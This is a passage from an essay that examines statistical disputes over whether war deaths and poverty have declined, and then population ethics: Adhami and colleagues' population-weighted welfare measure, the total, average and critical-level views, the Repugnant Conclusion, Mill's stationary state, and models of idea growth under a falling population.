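Across 295 societies, the exponent X was 0.86. Because this is below 1, armies grew more slowly than populations. A society ten times larger would have an army only about seven times larger, so a smaller share of its people would fight. Deaths grew faster than armies, with an exponent of 1.18 across 430 conflicts, so an army ten times larger would mean about fifteen times as many deaths. For countries in the two world wars, Oka and colleagues compared deaths directly with population and found an exponent of 0.82. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.03, so these data don't rule out a death rate that stays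 the same as countries get larger.

After adjusting for size, Oka and colleagues found no significant difference between small-scale societies and states that were at war or had conscription, either in how many people they committed or in how deadly their conflicts were. This is weak evidence that the two are alike, because the sample of army sizes included only 18 small-scale societies. When analysed separately, small-scale societies and states both had an exponent of 0.96, close to simple proportion, but K was 0.08 for small-scale societies and 0.02 for states. This complicates the argument because it looks more like a difference between two kinds of society than a smooth effect of size, though the estimates of K are very imprecise.

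Small groups also produce extreme rates by chance. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller gave the example that rates of death by poisoning in the United States vary far more between counties than between states, because a few deaths greatly change the rate in a tiny county. Similarly, a selection of the most violent tribes may partly be a selection of small tribes that had a terrible year.

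Oka and colleagues accept that an individual's chance of dying in a conflict falls as societies grow, so none of this shows that people in large societies face a higher risk than Pinker thought. This lower risk is material progress whatever the cause, but it is moral progress only if people or their institutions have become less willing to kill. If size itself protects people, larger groups have instrumental value, but existing groups could get the same protection by uniting, without any increase in the world's population.

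### Whether war has really declined

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Some statisticians doubt that this shows a lasting change, because a few rare, enormous wars cause most war deaths. The decades since 1945 may just be the time between two such wars.

Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 conflicts and mass killings from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Those with at least five million deaths occurred on average 93 years apart. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of any given sixty years passing without one is about 52 per cent, so a gap of that length is no reason to think that the risk has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large conflicts over the last 500 years, and conclude that the data support neither a lasting change nor the absence of one. Elsewhere in the paper they say that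 their results refute the claim that the world has become more peaceful, but a lack of evidence for that claim is not enough to refute it.

Braumoeller hoped to find that Pinker was right, and in *Only the Dead* (2019) he tested whether wars had become rarer or less deadly over the last two centuries. In one test, he compared the rate of conflict before and after a given year, then reshuffled the data thousands of times to see how often chance alone produced so large a difference. According to Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he found that the median rate at which states started conflicts, excluding the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He found no decline in how deadly wars were.

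Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports Braumoeller's estimate that if states fight 50 wars in the next century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that one of them will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle. His data cover only battle deaths because records of civilian deaths are much worse. The data also don't account for medicine's effect on survival. If soldiers are now more likely to survive their wounds, a constant number of deaths may mean that more people are being shot.

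Other statisticians do find changes. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used methods designed for data with a few huge values. They detected shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. The dispute over the underlying risk of war is therefore still open, but people who lived through the decades after 1945 were spared another world war, even if they were lucky. Pinker says he is claiming only that violence fell in the past, not that it will stay low.

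War deaths rose in 2025, both in number and as a share of world population. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, counted about 245,000 deaths, up from 188,000 in 2024, making 2025 the third deadliest year since 1989. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, gives a total of more than 255,000 and counts 65 active conflicts, the most since 1946. The main causes of the deaths were the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the massacres in Sudan. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports that deaths from one-sided violence, such as the massacre of civilians, rose more than fivefold to about 76,500. Deaths in fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, fell to their lowest level since 2013. World population grew by only about 1 per cent in the year, so the overall death rate rose almost as much as the number of deaths, to about 3 per 100,000 people.

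### Adding homicides to atrocities

Pinker describes a fall in everyday murder and argues separately that the atrocities of the twentieth century had precedents. Karnofsky tried to combine the two in GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?* He took White's hundred deadliest atrocities, spread each death toll over the years the atrocity lasted, and divided by world population. This addresses a problem in Pinker's list, which compares a six-year war directly with a slave trade that lasted more than a thousand years.

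Atrocities killed about 98 people per 100,000 each year in the thirteenth century, 105 in the seventeenth and 81 in the twentieth. Before the thirteenth century, the figure was usually below 20. The two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao alone killed about 50 people per 100,000 a year, averaged over the twentieth century. That is enough to cancel the fall in European homicide from roughly 30–40 per 100,000 a year in the late Middle Ages to about 3 in the eighteenth century.

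The estimates are fragile. The estimated rate for the eighth century is 38, but it would be close to 100 with White's original figure for the An Lushan revolt. Nobody knows the homicide rate outside Europe for most of history, so Karnofsky guessed it. The totals also include famines, and a reader, David Roodman, objected that most people would not call the famines under Stalin and Mao violence.

In 2015, Karnofsky thought total violence had probably fallen. In the later version, Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, he finds it unclear whether the rate of violent death fell at all between 500 BCE and the middle of the twentieth century. He still thinks people today are much safer than very early humans were, and that homicides and atrocities have been low for the last fifty years or so. So even when violence is measured as a rate, as Pinker measures it, it may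 have declined much less steadily than he describes.

### The number of poor people

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than a fixed amount a day, adjusted for prices in each country. It bases this line on the national poverty lines of the world's poorest countries. In June 2025, the Bank raised the line from $2.15 in 2017 prices to $3.00 in 2021 prices, partly because prices had risen and partly because several poor countries had adopted higher lines. This change in definition increased the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9.0 to 10.5 per cent of the world's population.

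By the new poverty line, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, or 43 per cent of humanity. In 2025 the number was a little over 800 million, or about 10 per cent. The world's population grew by almost three billion over the same period, but adding better-off people lowers only the share who are poor, so it cannot explain the fall in their number.

The share of people in extreme poverty has sometimes fallen while the number has risen. Using a lower poverty line, the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson (2002) estimated in *Inequality Among World Citizens* that the share fell from 84 per cent in 1820 to 55 per cent in 1950, while the number rose from about 0.9 billion to 1.4 billion. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share has also fallen since 1990 while the number has risen.

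### From halving the number to halving the share

At the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996, governments promised to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, they promised instead to halve the proportion of people who were hungry or living on less than a dollar a day. The United Nations later measured progress from 1990 and used the population of developing countries as the denominator. The philosopher Thomas Pogge complains in *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal* (2004) that each change made the promise easier to keep.

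The arithmetic supports Pogge. The population of developing countries grew by about 45 per cent between 1990 and 2015. Halving the share of people who were poor would leave 0.5 × 1.45 = 0.725 times as many poor people, so governments could meet the goal by reducing their number by only 27 per cent. Because the baseline was 1990, governments could also count China's large gains from the decade before they made the promise.

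The change mattered most for hunger. In *The State of Food Insecurity in the World 2015*, UN agencies estimated that the share of undernourished people in developing regions had fallen from 23.3 to 12.9 per cent since 1990–92, nearly meeting the new goal. The number of undernourished people worldwide had fallen by only about a fifth, from about 1,010 million to 795 million, so governments missed the Rome target by a wide margin.

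Pogge is right that governments replaced a demanding promise with a weaker one and kept the word "halve", but this doesn't show that the number of poor people is always the better measure of progress. If fewer children in poor families die, that number goes up, though nobody is worse off and many parents have been spared the death of a child. A government that saved those children could look worse by the Rome standard than one that let them die. The share of people in poverty also falls when poor people die, so neither measure should be used without mortality figures.

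### Hickel and the defenders of the decline

The anthropologist Jason Hickel disputes the whole account of falling poverty. In *Bill Gates says poverty is decreasing. He couldn't be more wrong*, published in The Guardian in January 2019, he argues that no real survey data exist for the period before 1981. Estimates for the nineteenth century rely on reconstructed national income, and Hickel thinks these leave out what people lost when colonisers and landowners took the land, forests and livestock they depended on. Such people might earn more money and still be worse off.

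In *How do we know the history of extreme poverty?*, Joe Hasell and Max Roser (2019) reply that historians try to include the value of food that families grew for themselves, so a move from farming to wages doesn't automatically count as a gain. They also point to independent evidence such as improved health. This answers the claim that the estimates count only money, but it cannot show that they value a shared forest correctly, or that people who were forced off their land gained from the change within their own lifetimes.

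Hickel also considers the World Bank's line far too low and prefers $7.40 a day, which he links to adequate nutrition and a normal lifespan. By his figures, the share of people below that line fell from about 71 per cent in 1981 to 58 per cent in 2013, but the number rose from 3.2 billion to 4.2 billion. Hickel emphasises this rise, while those who argue that poverty has declined emphasise the falling share.

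If the share had stayed at 71 per cent, about 5.1 billion people would have been below the line in 2013, some 900 million more than there were. Populations grew fastest in poor countries, so the fall in the share does not look like the result of adding people who were never at risk of poverty. Most of the additional people were born where poverty was common, and the share could fall only if many of them, or their neighbours, came to live better than people there had before. The typical person's chances of living above the line improved. But the number of people living on less than Hickel thinks anyone needs still rose by a billion, and someone who asks how much deprivation remains, or how much it would cost to end it, has to use that number.

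By the World Bank's poverty line, both the share and the number of people in extreme poverty have fallen since 1990, so Hickel's preference for numbers makes little difference for that period. His disagreement with the defenders about those years is mostly over how much a person needs to live on.

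## Mexico and Japan: measuring growth when people are counted too

Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew about sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico. Mexico's population roughly tripled over the same period, while Japan's rose by about 30 per cent. Economists usually compare countries per person, so they call Japan a growth miracle and consider Mexico's record below average. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) also gives a country credit for the number of people living in it. By this measure, welfare grew by 8.6 per cent a year in Mexico and 4.9 per cent in Japan.

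The measure assumes the total view. The economists Mohamad Adhami, Mark Bils, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow say they do not claim this view is right. They also make no policy recommendations, because they leave out the effects of a larger population on pollution, ideas and skills. They aim to show how much the choice between total and per-person measures matters.

Adhami and colleagues made a stronger claim in early drafts. In February 2024 they wrote that social welfare "should arguably include the number of people", under the subtitle "The Greatest Good for the Greatest Number". In the abstract of the January 2025 version, which supplies most of the figures below, they wrote only that welfare may depend on the number of people. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Population and Welfare* (2023), telling readers to "reject its implications at your peril".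 According to RePEc, an index of economic research, the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the paper in October 2026.

### A growth rate for total welfare

Suppose a country has N people, each of whom consumes c a year and has a yearly welfare of u(c). Total welfare is then:

W = N × u(c)

More consumption raises welfare, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Let u′(c) be the welfare gained from one more dollar. If the population grows at a rate g_N and consumption per person at a rate g_c, total welfare grows at this rate:

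growth of W = g_N + [u′(c)c ÷ u(c)] × g_c

The term in brackets is the percentage by which a person's welfare rises when consumption rises by 1 per cent. Adhami and colleagues divide the whole equation by this term, so that consumption growth has a weight of one and the result is easy to compare with ordinary growth figures:

consumption-equivalent growth = v(c) × g_N + g_c, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ [u′(c)c]

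This is how fast consumption per person would have to grow, with a constant population, to raise total welfare as much as it actually rose. The weight v(c) is the value of a year of one person's life. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts that value into dollars, and dividing by c expresses it as a multiple of a year's consumption. The formula gives growth in consumption per person if v is 0 and growth in total consumption if v is 1.

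The formula expresses the disputed premise exactly. If a country gained 1 per cent more people who lived just as the existing ones do, measured welfare would grow by v(c) per cent, even though consumption per person stayed the same. Like income per person, the measure rises if households start paying each other to cook dinner.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists estimate how much people value their lives partly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Suppose 100,000 workers each accept an additional 1-in-100,000 risk of death for $74. Together they receive $7.4 million, and on average one more of them will die. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is the total that many people accept for each taking a small risk, and hardly anyone would agree to certain death for that amount.

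The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a value of $7.4 million in 2006 prices. A middle-aged American in 2006 could expect to live about 40 more years, which makes each year worth $7.4 million ÷ 40 = $185,000. Consumption per person, including what the government provided, was $38,000. So for the United States in 2006:

v(c) = $185,000 ÷ $38,000 = 4.87

With v at 4.87, a 1 per cent increase in the number of Americans counts for as much as a rise of nearly 5 per cent in each American's consumption. The weight on population is high because extra consumption does little for people who already have a lot. One per cent more consumption raises an American's welfare by only about 0.2 per cent.

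Good estimates are scarce for poorer countries, so Adhami and colleagues extrapolate from the American figure. They assume that u(c) = 4.87 + log c, where log is the natural logarithm and c is consumption relative to the American level in 2006. Then u′(c)c equals 1, so v(c) equals u(c). In 2019, v(c) was about 5 in the United States and just under 2 in Ethiopia. An additional Ethiopian therefore adds less than half as much to total welfare as an additional American, because each person's welfare in the formula depends only on consumption.

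The function also sets the level of consumption at which a life stops being worth living. Welfare reaches zero at about 0.8 per cent of American consumption in 2006, or roughly $290 a year. The poorest case in the data, Zimbabwe in 1995, was just above that level.

### The results for 101 countries

Mexico's population grew by 2.1 per cent a year and its v(c) averaged 3.4, so population growth contributed about 3.4 × 2.1 = 7.1 percentage points. The paper's figure is 6.8, mainly because the paper multiplies the two numbers for each year before averaging. Adding consumption growth of 1.8 per cent to 6.8 gives 8.6. For Japan, the same calculation gives 1.7 points from population and 3.2 from consumption, or 4.9 in total.

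| Country | Consumption growth per person (% a year) | Population growth (% a year) | Average v(c) | Contribution of population (points) | Consumption-equivalent growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| United States | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| China | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Japan | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Ethiopia | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
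| Germany | 2.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

Across 101 countries, consumption-equivalent growth averaged 6.2 per cent a year, compared with 2.1 per cent for consumption per person. Population growth accounted for two thirds of consumption-equivalent growth, or about half if larger countries count for more in the average. Under the consumption-equivalent measure, Mexico rises from the 36th percentile to the 88th and Kenya from the 23rd to the 61st, while China falls from about the 90th to the 45th, Japan to the 32nd and Germany to the 11th.

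Total welfare itself grew more slowly than figures like 6.2 per cent, which express gains in welfare as equivalent gains in consumption. These figures are larger because it takes a lot of extra consumption to produce a small gain in welfare. By the earlier equation for W, total welfare grew by roughly 2.1 + 1.8 ÷ 3.4 = 2.6 per cent a year in Mexico and 1.3 per cent in Japan. The choice of units also explains the paper's most dramatic result, a 3,700-fold rise in the world's consumption-equivalent welfare since 1500, when consumption per person rose only about twentyfold. The share of growth that comes from population is the same in either unit.

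The measure can rise while people get poorer. In sub-Saharan Africa in the 1990s, consumption per person fell by 1.4 per cent a year, but population growth contributed 3.7 points, so measured welfare rose by 2.3 per cent a year. The reverse happened in Japan in the 2010s, where consumption per person rose by 0.4 per cent a year but measured welfare fell by 0.3 per cent because the population shrank by 0.15 per cent. Someone who holds the total view can accept both results, but they will seem backwards to someone who thinks progress means better lives.

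### How much depends on the assumptions

Adhami and colleagues repeat the calculation with other assumptions about the value of life. Halving the value of a statistical life gives growth of 4.8 per cent a year in Mexico and 4.0 per cent in Japan. Setting v to 1 everywhere gives 3.8 and 3.7 per cent. Mexico overtakes Japan once v is above about 0.9, the ratio of Japan's lead in consumption growth (1.4 points) to Mexico's lead in population growth (1.6 points). So the ranking of these two countries hardly depends on the exact value of a statistical life, but it does require giving population growth almost as much weight as consumption growth.

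With the value of a statistical life halved, the original function would also give a negative v in 67 of the 101 countries in 1960, which would mean that the average life there was not worth living. Adhami and colleagues avoid this by changing the function so that v never falls below zero in their data. That is sensible, since people in poor countries plainly value their lives, but this check then rests on the assumption that additional people never lower total welfare.

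Other adjustments make less difference on average. Allowing for inequality lowers average growth from 6.1 to 6.0 per cent in a sample of 90 countries, though South Africa's growth rate falls by 0.8 percentage points. Crediting migrants to the country where they were born changes the results a lot for some countries, but the adjusted and original figures still correlate at 0.92.

For six countries, Adhami and colleagues also use a fuller model that includes leisure and parents' concern for their children. They describe most of the resulting changes as modest, but the fuller model lowers Mexico's growth figure for 2006 to 2019 from 6.5 to 3.4 per cent a year. The main reason is that parents also benefit when their children consume more, so consumption counts for more relative to extra people.

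### Longer lives and additional births

A population can grow because more people are born or because people live longer. Those who deny that extra people make the world better can still welcome longer lives. To separate the two causes, Adhami and colleagues simulated population growth in 24 mostly rich countries with death rates at each age held at their initial level. Growth would have been 0.53 per cent a year instead of 0.72, so about a quarter of the actual growth came from longer lives.

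The share of population growth that comes from longer lives varies widely between countries. According to Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare*, Portugal and Czechia would have had almost no population growth without longer lives. Japan's population growth would have been 0.15 per cent instead of 0.51, so longer lives account for about 70 per cent of it. By this rough reckoning, about 1.2 of the 1.7 points that population contributes to Japan's welfare growth don't depend on valuing additional births. Mexico is not among the 24 countries.

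Consumption per person doesn't count longer lives. If everyone lives to 80 instead of 60 and consumes the same amount each year, the figure doesn't change. This is a good reason to want a better measure, but a measure can count longer lives without counting extra births, as Jones and Klenow's earlier per-person measure does. Adhami and colleagues blur this distinction in one of the 2024 drafts, where they argue that population matters because a catastrophe that killed 20 per cent of a country's people would be a profound tragedy even if the survivors consumed as much as before. The victims' loss is enough to explain why it would be a tragedy.

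### From avoiding death to being born

The estimate of v(c) comes from what people want in return for accepting a risk of dying. An American would want nearly 5 per cent more consumption to accept a life 1 per cent shorter. To apply the estimate to births, Adhami and colleagues assume that this American would want the same increase to accept a 1 per cent chance of never having been born. No one has ever faced that gamble, because anyone who could consider it already exists.

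Adhami and colleagues defend the assumption as a natural starting point. They acknowledge that an extra year late in life may be worth more than an average year because people have built up relationships and experience, or worth less because their health is worse. They don't discuss a more basic difference, which is that someone who dies loses the years they would have lived, but if someone is never born, there is nobody to lose those years.

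Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, quote Deaton's estimate that China's Great Leap Forward of 1958–61 starved about 35 million people to death and prevented perhaps 40 million births. In the formula, N falls by one whether a person dies or is never born, so in a year when all of these people would have been alive, the missing births count for more than the deaths. A defender of the total view could also count the victims' suffering, the survivors' grief and the disappointment of people who wanted children. The famine would then count as much worse, but the missing births would still count in full, which many people would find hard to believe.

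Wage data show how much people value the years they expect to live, which may be a fair guide to how good those years are for them. But the data cannot settle whether adding another person who values life just as much makes the world better. Someone with the neutrality intuition can accept the $7.4 million figure and still give additional births no weight.

The value of a statistical life is also an unreliable measure of how good people's lives are. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use changes in it to estimate how US living standards have changed. They find that lifetime welfare may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional calculations from consumption suggest that it roughly doubled. If the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points higher than the one they use, their method implies that lifetime welfare fell by more than half.

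### Three axioms for the total view

Adhami and colleagues summarise a more direct argument that philosophers and economists make for the total view. It starts from three axioms that seem hard to reject, and an example shows how they work together.

Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10. We add 90 people with a welfare of 1, which is low but positive, so they are glad to be alive. Nobody else is affected. The axiom of mere addition implies that this is no worse. Next, we share the total of 190 equally, so that everyone has 1.9. This is no worse either, according to non-anti-egalitarianism, the axiom that inequality is never preferable in itself. Finally, we raise everyone to 2. This is better by same-number Pareto, the axiom that an outcome is better if the number of people is the same and everyone is better off. It follows that having 100 people at level 2 is better than having ten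 at level 10.

Adhami and colleagues report that, given some technical conditions, these axioms imply the total view. Combined with the other two axioms, mere addition has the same consequences as the claim that more people is better, although it looks much weaker. It requires only that extra people with lives worth living do not make things worse. To avoid these consequences, one must reject one of the axioms or deny that the steps together lead to the conclusion.

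Giving population less weight does not avoid the choice. Suppose we multiply average welfare by the square root of the population instead of by the population itself. A hundred people at level 10 then score √100 × 10 = 100. If we add another hundred people at level 1, the average falls to 5.5 and the score to √200 × 5.5 ≈ 78. This compromise violates mere addition, because adding people whose lives are worth living lowers the score even when no one else is affected.

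### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). With the function u(c) = 4.87 + log c, 300 million people who consume as much as Americans did in 2006 have a total welfare of 300 million × 4.87 ≈ 1.46 billion. If 15 billion people each consume about $320 a year, each has a welfare of only 0.1, but their total is 15 billion × 0.1 = 1.5 billion. The larger population is therefore better on the total view, although all its members are destitute and together they consume less than half as much as the smaller population.

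Adhami and colleagues reply that their results don't require the total view to hold in such extreme cases, because they apply it only to people who actually lived between 1960 and 2019. This is a reasonable defence of the figures for Mexico, where consumption per person tripled. It works less well for sub-Saharan Africa in the 1990s, where the measure rose while people became poorer. A long enough series of such decades would end in the Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which decade was the first that wasn't an improvement.

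Other defenders question how much the Repugnant Conclusion matters. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) argue that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies this conclusion. They worry that attention to this one implication has crowded out other considerations. They leave open whether the best theory implies it, so they are not endorsing the total view. One could also accept their claim and still consider the conclusion a serious drawback that other advantages might outweigh.

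In *Repugnant conclusions* (2021), Spears and Budolfson go further and argue that every plausible theory faces some version of the problem, so the problem cannot help anyone choose between theories. The average view avoids Parfit's version but not all the others. Suppose 1,000 people already live in misery at level −10, and we can add either ten people at level 100 or 100,000 people at level 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living. Adding the ten raises the average to about −8.9, while adding the 100,000 raises it to 0, so the average view favours adding the 100,000.

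This shows that the average view has a similar problem, but the two may not be equally bad. In Parfit's case, a huge number of poor lives counts as better than a world where everyone flourishes. The average view favours the poor lives here only because so many people are already miserable. Someone could reasonably find the result in Parfit's case much harder to accept.

### The sadistic conclusion

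The average view has a worse implication, that adding a few people whose lives are torment can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. Suppose 100 people are at level 10. Adding one person at level −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people at level 8 lowers it to 9. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the tormented person, even though the 100 others would live nearly as well as the people already there.

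Adhami and colleagues suggest that Kantian principles could limit what anyone may do to raise the average or the total. For example, a rule against killing would stop people from raising the average by killing those below it. But rules about actions don't resolve the sadistic conclusion, which is about which outcome is better and would be just as troubling if the new people appeared by chance.

In practice, the choice between views often matters less than these examples suggest. Kuruc and colleagues report that policy comparisons often lead to the same recommendations under very different views about the value of extra lives. The views give different answers in examples that add people without affecting anyone else, but real policies usually do affect others. Even views that support the same policies can give different answers about the past, as they do about whether Mexico or Japan made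 more progress.

### Critical-level views

An extra person makes the world better on the total view if their welfare is above zero, and on the average view if it is above the current average. A critical-level view sets the threshold at some fixed positive level, k. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed this approach, under which the value of an outcome is:

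W = N × (u(c) − k)

If k is 2, a person with a welfare of 5 adds 3, and a person with a welfare of 1 subtracts 1. With the logarithmic function, the weight on population growth falls from v(c) to v(c) − k, so growth is 8.6 − 2.1k for Mexico and 4.9 − 0.5k for Japan. If k is 1, Mexico stays ahead, with 6.5 per cent to Japan's 4.4. If k is 2.3, equivalent to living on roughly $3,000 a year in 2006 prices, both grow at about 3.8 per cent. If k is any higher, Japan made more progress. The comparison therefore depends on how good a life has to be before adding it counts as an improvement, which cannot be determined from wage data either.

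This calculation is a little unfair to critical-level views because it subtracts k for every year that anyone lives. If a poor person lives an extra year with welfare below k, that year makes the outcome worse. Applying the critical level once to each person's lifetime welfare avoids this, but a measure based on one year at a time cannot take lifetime welfare into account.

Critical-level views soften the Repugnant Conclusion, since only lives above k can outweigh a smaller number of excellent lives. But they violate mere addition and have their own version of the sadistic conclusion. If k is 2, adding 100 people at level 1 lowers the total by 100, while adding one tormented person at level −10 lowers it by only 12. A lower k makes such cases rarer, but it also lets poorer lives outweigh excellent ones, and at zero the critical-level view becomes the total view.

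## Mill's stationary state and the case against a shrinking population

Eighteenth-century writers on government often treated a growing population as proof that a country was doing well, and some made it the main aim of politics. In 1848 John Stuart Mill argued that human life could keep improving after population stopped growing. Demographers now expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall, and some economists think an endless fall would be a great loss. They argue that fewer people would have fewer useful ideas, and that a world with fewer good lives is worse in itself. Only the second argument openly assumes that more people is better.

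### Rousseau, Paley and Condorcet

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that people form political societies to preserve themselves and prosper, and that the surest sign of success is a rise in their numbers. He concluded that, other things being equal, the best government is the one under which citizens multiply most without immigration or colonies. Rousseau used population growth as an indicator of good government, so he didn't have to think that extra citizens are good in themselves. It was a reasonable indicator when hunger and disease killed many children. It works badly today because people tend to have more children in poorer countries than in richer ones.

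The English clergyman William Paley went further in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), calling the decay of population "the greatest evil that a state can suffer". He thought that a country's happiness is roughly proportional to its number of inhabitants, so ten healthy people with enough to live on have more happiness between them than five people with every luxury. His argument combines the total view with the factual claim that luxury cannot make a life twice as good. Mexico overtakes Japan in Adhami and colleagues' measure for much the same reason.

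The Marquis de Condorcet took a different view in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published in 1795, a year after his death. He was answering the worry that progress would defeat itself, because healthier people would have more children until food ran short. He thought this was a long way off, and expected that by then people would know that their duty to those not yet born is "not to give them existence but to give them happiness".

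Condorcet's remark is about duty, but an act can be good without being a duty, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. So one can agree with Condorcet that nobody has to have children and still think that an additional happy life makes the world better.

### Mill's stationary state

Mill devoted a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) to the "stationary state", in which capital and population have stopped growing. Earlier economists had dreaded it, partly because Adam Smith had taught that workers do well only while wealth is increasing. Mill thought it would be considerably better than the society he lived in, where people got ahead by trampling and elbowing each other. He believed that only poor countries still needed much more production, and that rich countries needed to distribute wealth better, which would require smaller families.

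Mill also objected to crowding. He accepted that people must live fairly close together to cooperate and enjoy each other's company, but believed that the most populous countries were already dense enough for this. He thought more crowding could make life worse even if everyone had plenty of food and clothing, because people need solitude and because farming every acre would leave no room for wild plants and animals.

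Mill argued that progress could continue with a stationary population. He saw "as much scope as ever" for education and for moral and social improvement. People would also keep inventing things, and their inventions could shorten the working day instead of feeding more people. He doubted that the machines invented by his time had lightened anyone's daily work.

Mill did not want the earth to lose its wild places merely to support "a larger, but not a better or a happier population". This implies that extra people do not justify that loss, and his argument does not require the stronger claim that they are worth nothing. He also assumes that a population that isn't growing will keep producing inventions, an assumption that growth economists have since examined closely.

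### The projected decline

In *After the Spike*, the economists Spears and Geruso (2025) argue that the world is heading for a smaller population than almost anyone has planned for. Annual births peaked at 146 million in 2012. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10 billion in the 2080s, and other forecasters expect an earlier peak. Two thirds of people already live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population constant without immigration.

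The decline would continue even if birth rates fell no further. If every two adults have 1.6 children, the current average in the United States, each generation is about 80 per cent as large as the one before. At that rate, a population of 10 billion would shrink to about 1.1 billion (10 billion × 0.8¹⁰) after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and fewer than 30 billion more would ever be born if this rate continued.

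Spears and Geruso want the population to settle at some constant size rather than grow endlessly, and they say that no science can determine which size is best. They also insist that everyone should be free to have children or not. Mill wanted a constant population too, but unlike him, they think that people benefit greatly from the existence of billions of others.

The media scholar David Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, objects that nobody has ever been good at predicting social behaviour a century ahead. He suggests that by 2175 there might be so many empty buildings that people would choose larger families. But Spears and Geruso point to 26 countries where women's average number of children over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 since 1950. None of these countries has returned to a level that would keep its population constant. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of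 Persistently Low Global Fertility*, add that government incentives can greatly change the number of births in a given year without much changing how many children women eventually have.

This is good evidence against expecting a quick recovery but weaker evidence about the twenty-third century, because all 26 cases come from a period when the world's population was growing. Spears and Geruso themselves expect that some major change, good or bad, would interrupt the decline before the population fell to a few million.

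Karpf also argues that waiting does no harm because a later generation can decide to have more children, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates while governments delay. Spears and Geruso calculate that each decade of delay would make the eventual constant population 8 per cent smaller. Whether that is a harm depends on what the missing people would have done for others, or on whether their lives would have been good to add.

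### Why ideas depend on numbers

The argument about ideas starts from a difference between two kinds of goods, which Ord (2014) illustrates with hammers and songs in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*. Each hammer serves one user, so more people need more hammers. But once someone has recorded a song, any number of people can listen to it. Scientific discoveries can be shared in the same way. In 1978, doctors in Colombia developed a way of keeping underweight babies warm against their mothers' skin, and nurses in India now use it without preventing anyone else from doing so.

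The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what this means for living standards. Let A be the stock of ideas and N the number of people, a constant share of whom do research. Everyone can use every idea, so income per person rises in proportion to A. New ideas arrive at this rate:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

Here α measures how productive researchers are, λ is below 1 if they sometimes duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

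Suppose that β is above 0 and N is constant. As A rises, the right-hand side shrinks, so growth slows down. It can stay steady only if N^λ rises as fast as A^β. If n is the growth rate of the population and g is that of ideas, this means that λn = βg, or:

g = (λ ÷ β) × n

In the long run, growth in income per person is therefore proportional to population growth. With λ = 1 and β = 3, which fit studies of research productivity, population growth of 1 per cent a year raises income per person by about a third of 1 per cent a year. Incomes have grown faster than this over the past century partly because people also became better educated, and education levels cannot keep rising forever.

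If the population shrinks at a rate η, ideas keep accumulating but approach a ceiling:

highest income ÷ present income = [1 + βg₀ ÷ (λη)]^(1/β)

Here g₀ is the present growth rate. If income per person is growing at 1 per cent a year and the population shrinks at the same rate, the ceiling is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times present income. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. The table applies the same equation to three populations, with every figure given as a multiple of today's level.

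| Population | Size after 300 years | Income per person after 100 years | Income per person after 300 years | Highest possible income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1 per cent a year | 20 | 1.8 | 3.9 | No limit |
| Stays constant | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | No limit |
| Shrinks by 1 per cent a year | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Mill's assumption holds in this model, since a constant population keeps improving its living standards without limit, though more and more slowly. Even the shrinking population ends up richer than people are today. Jones adds that if people forgot ideas at a steady rate, living standards in a shrinking population would eventually fall.

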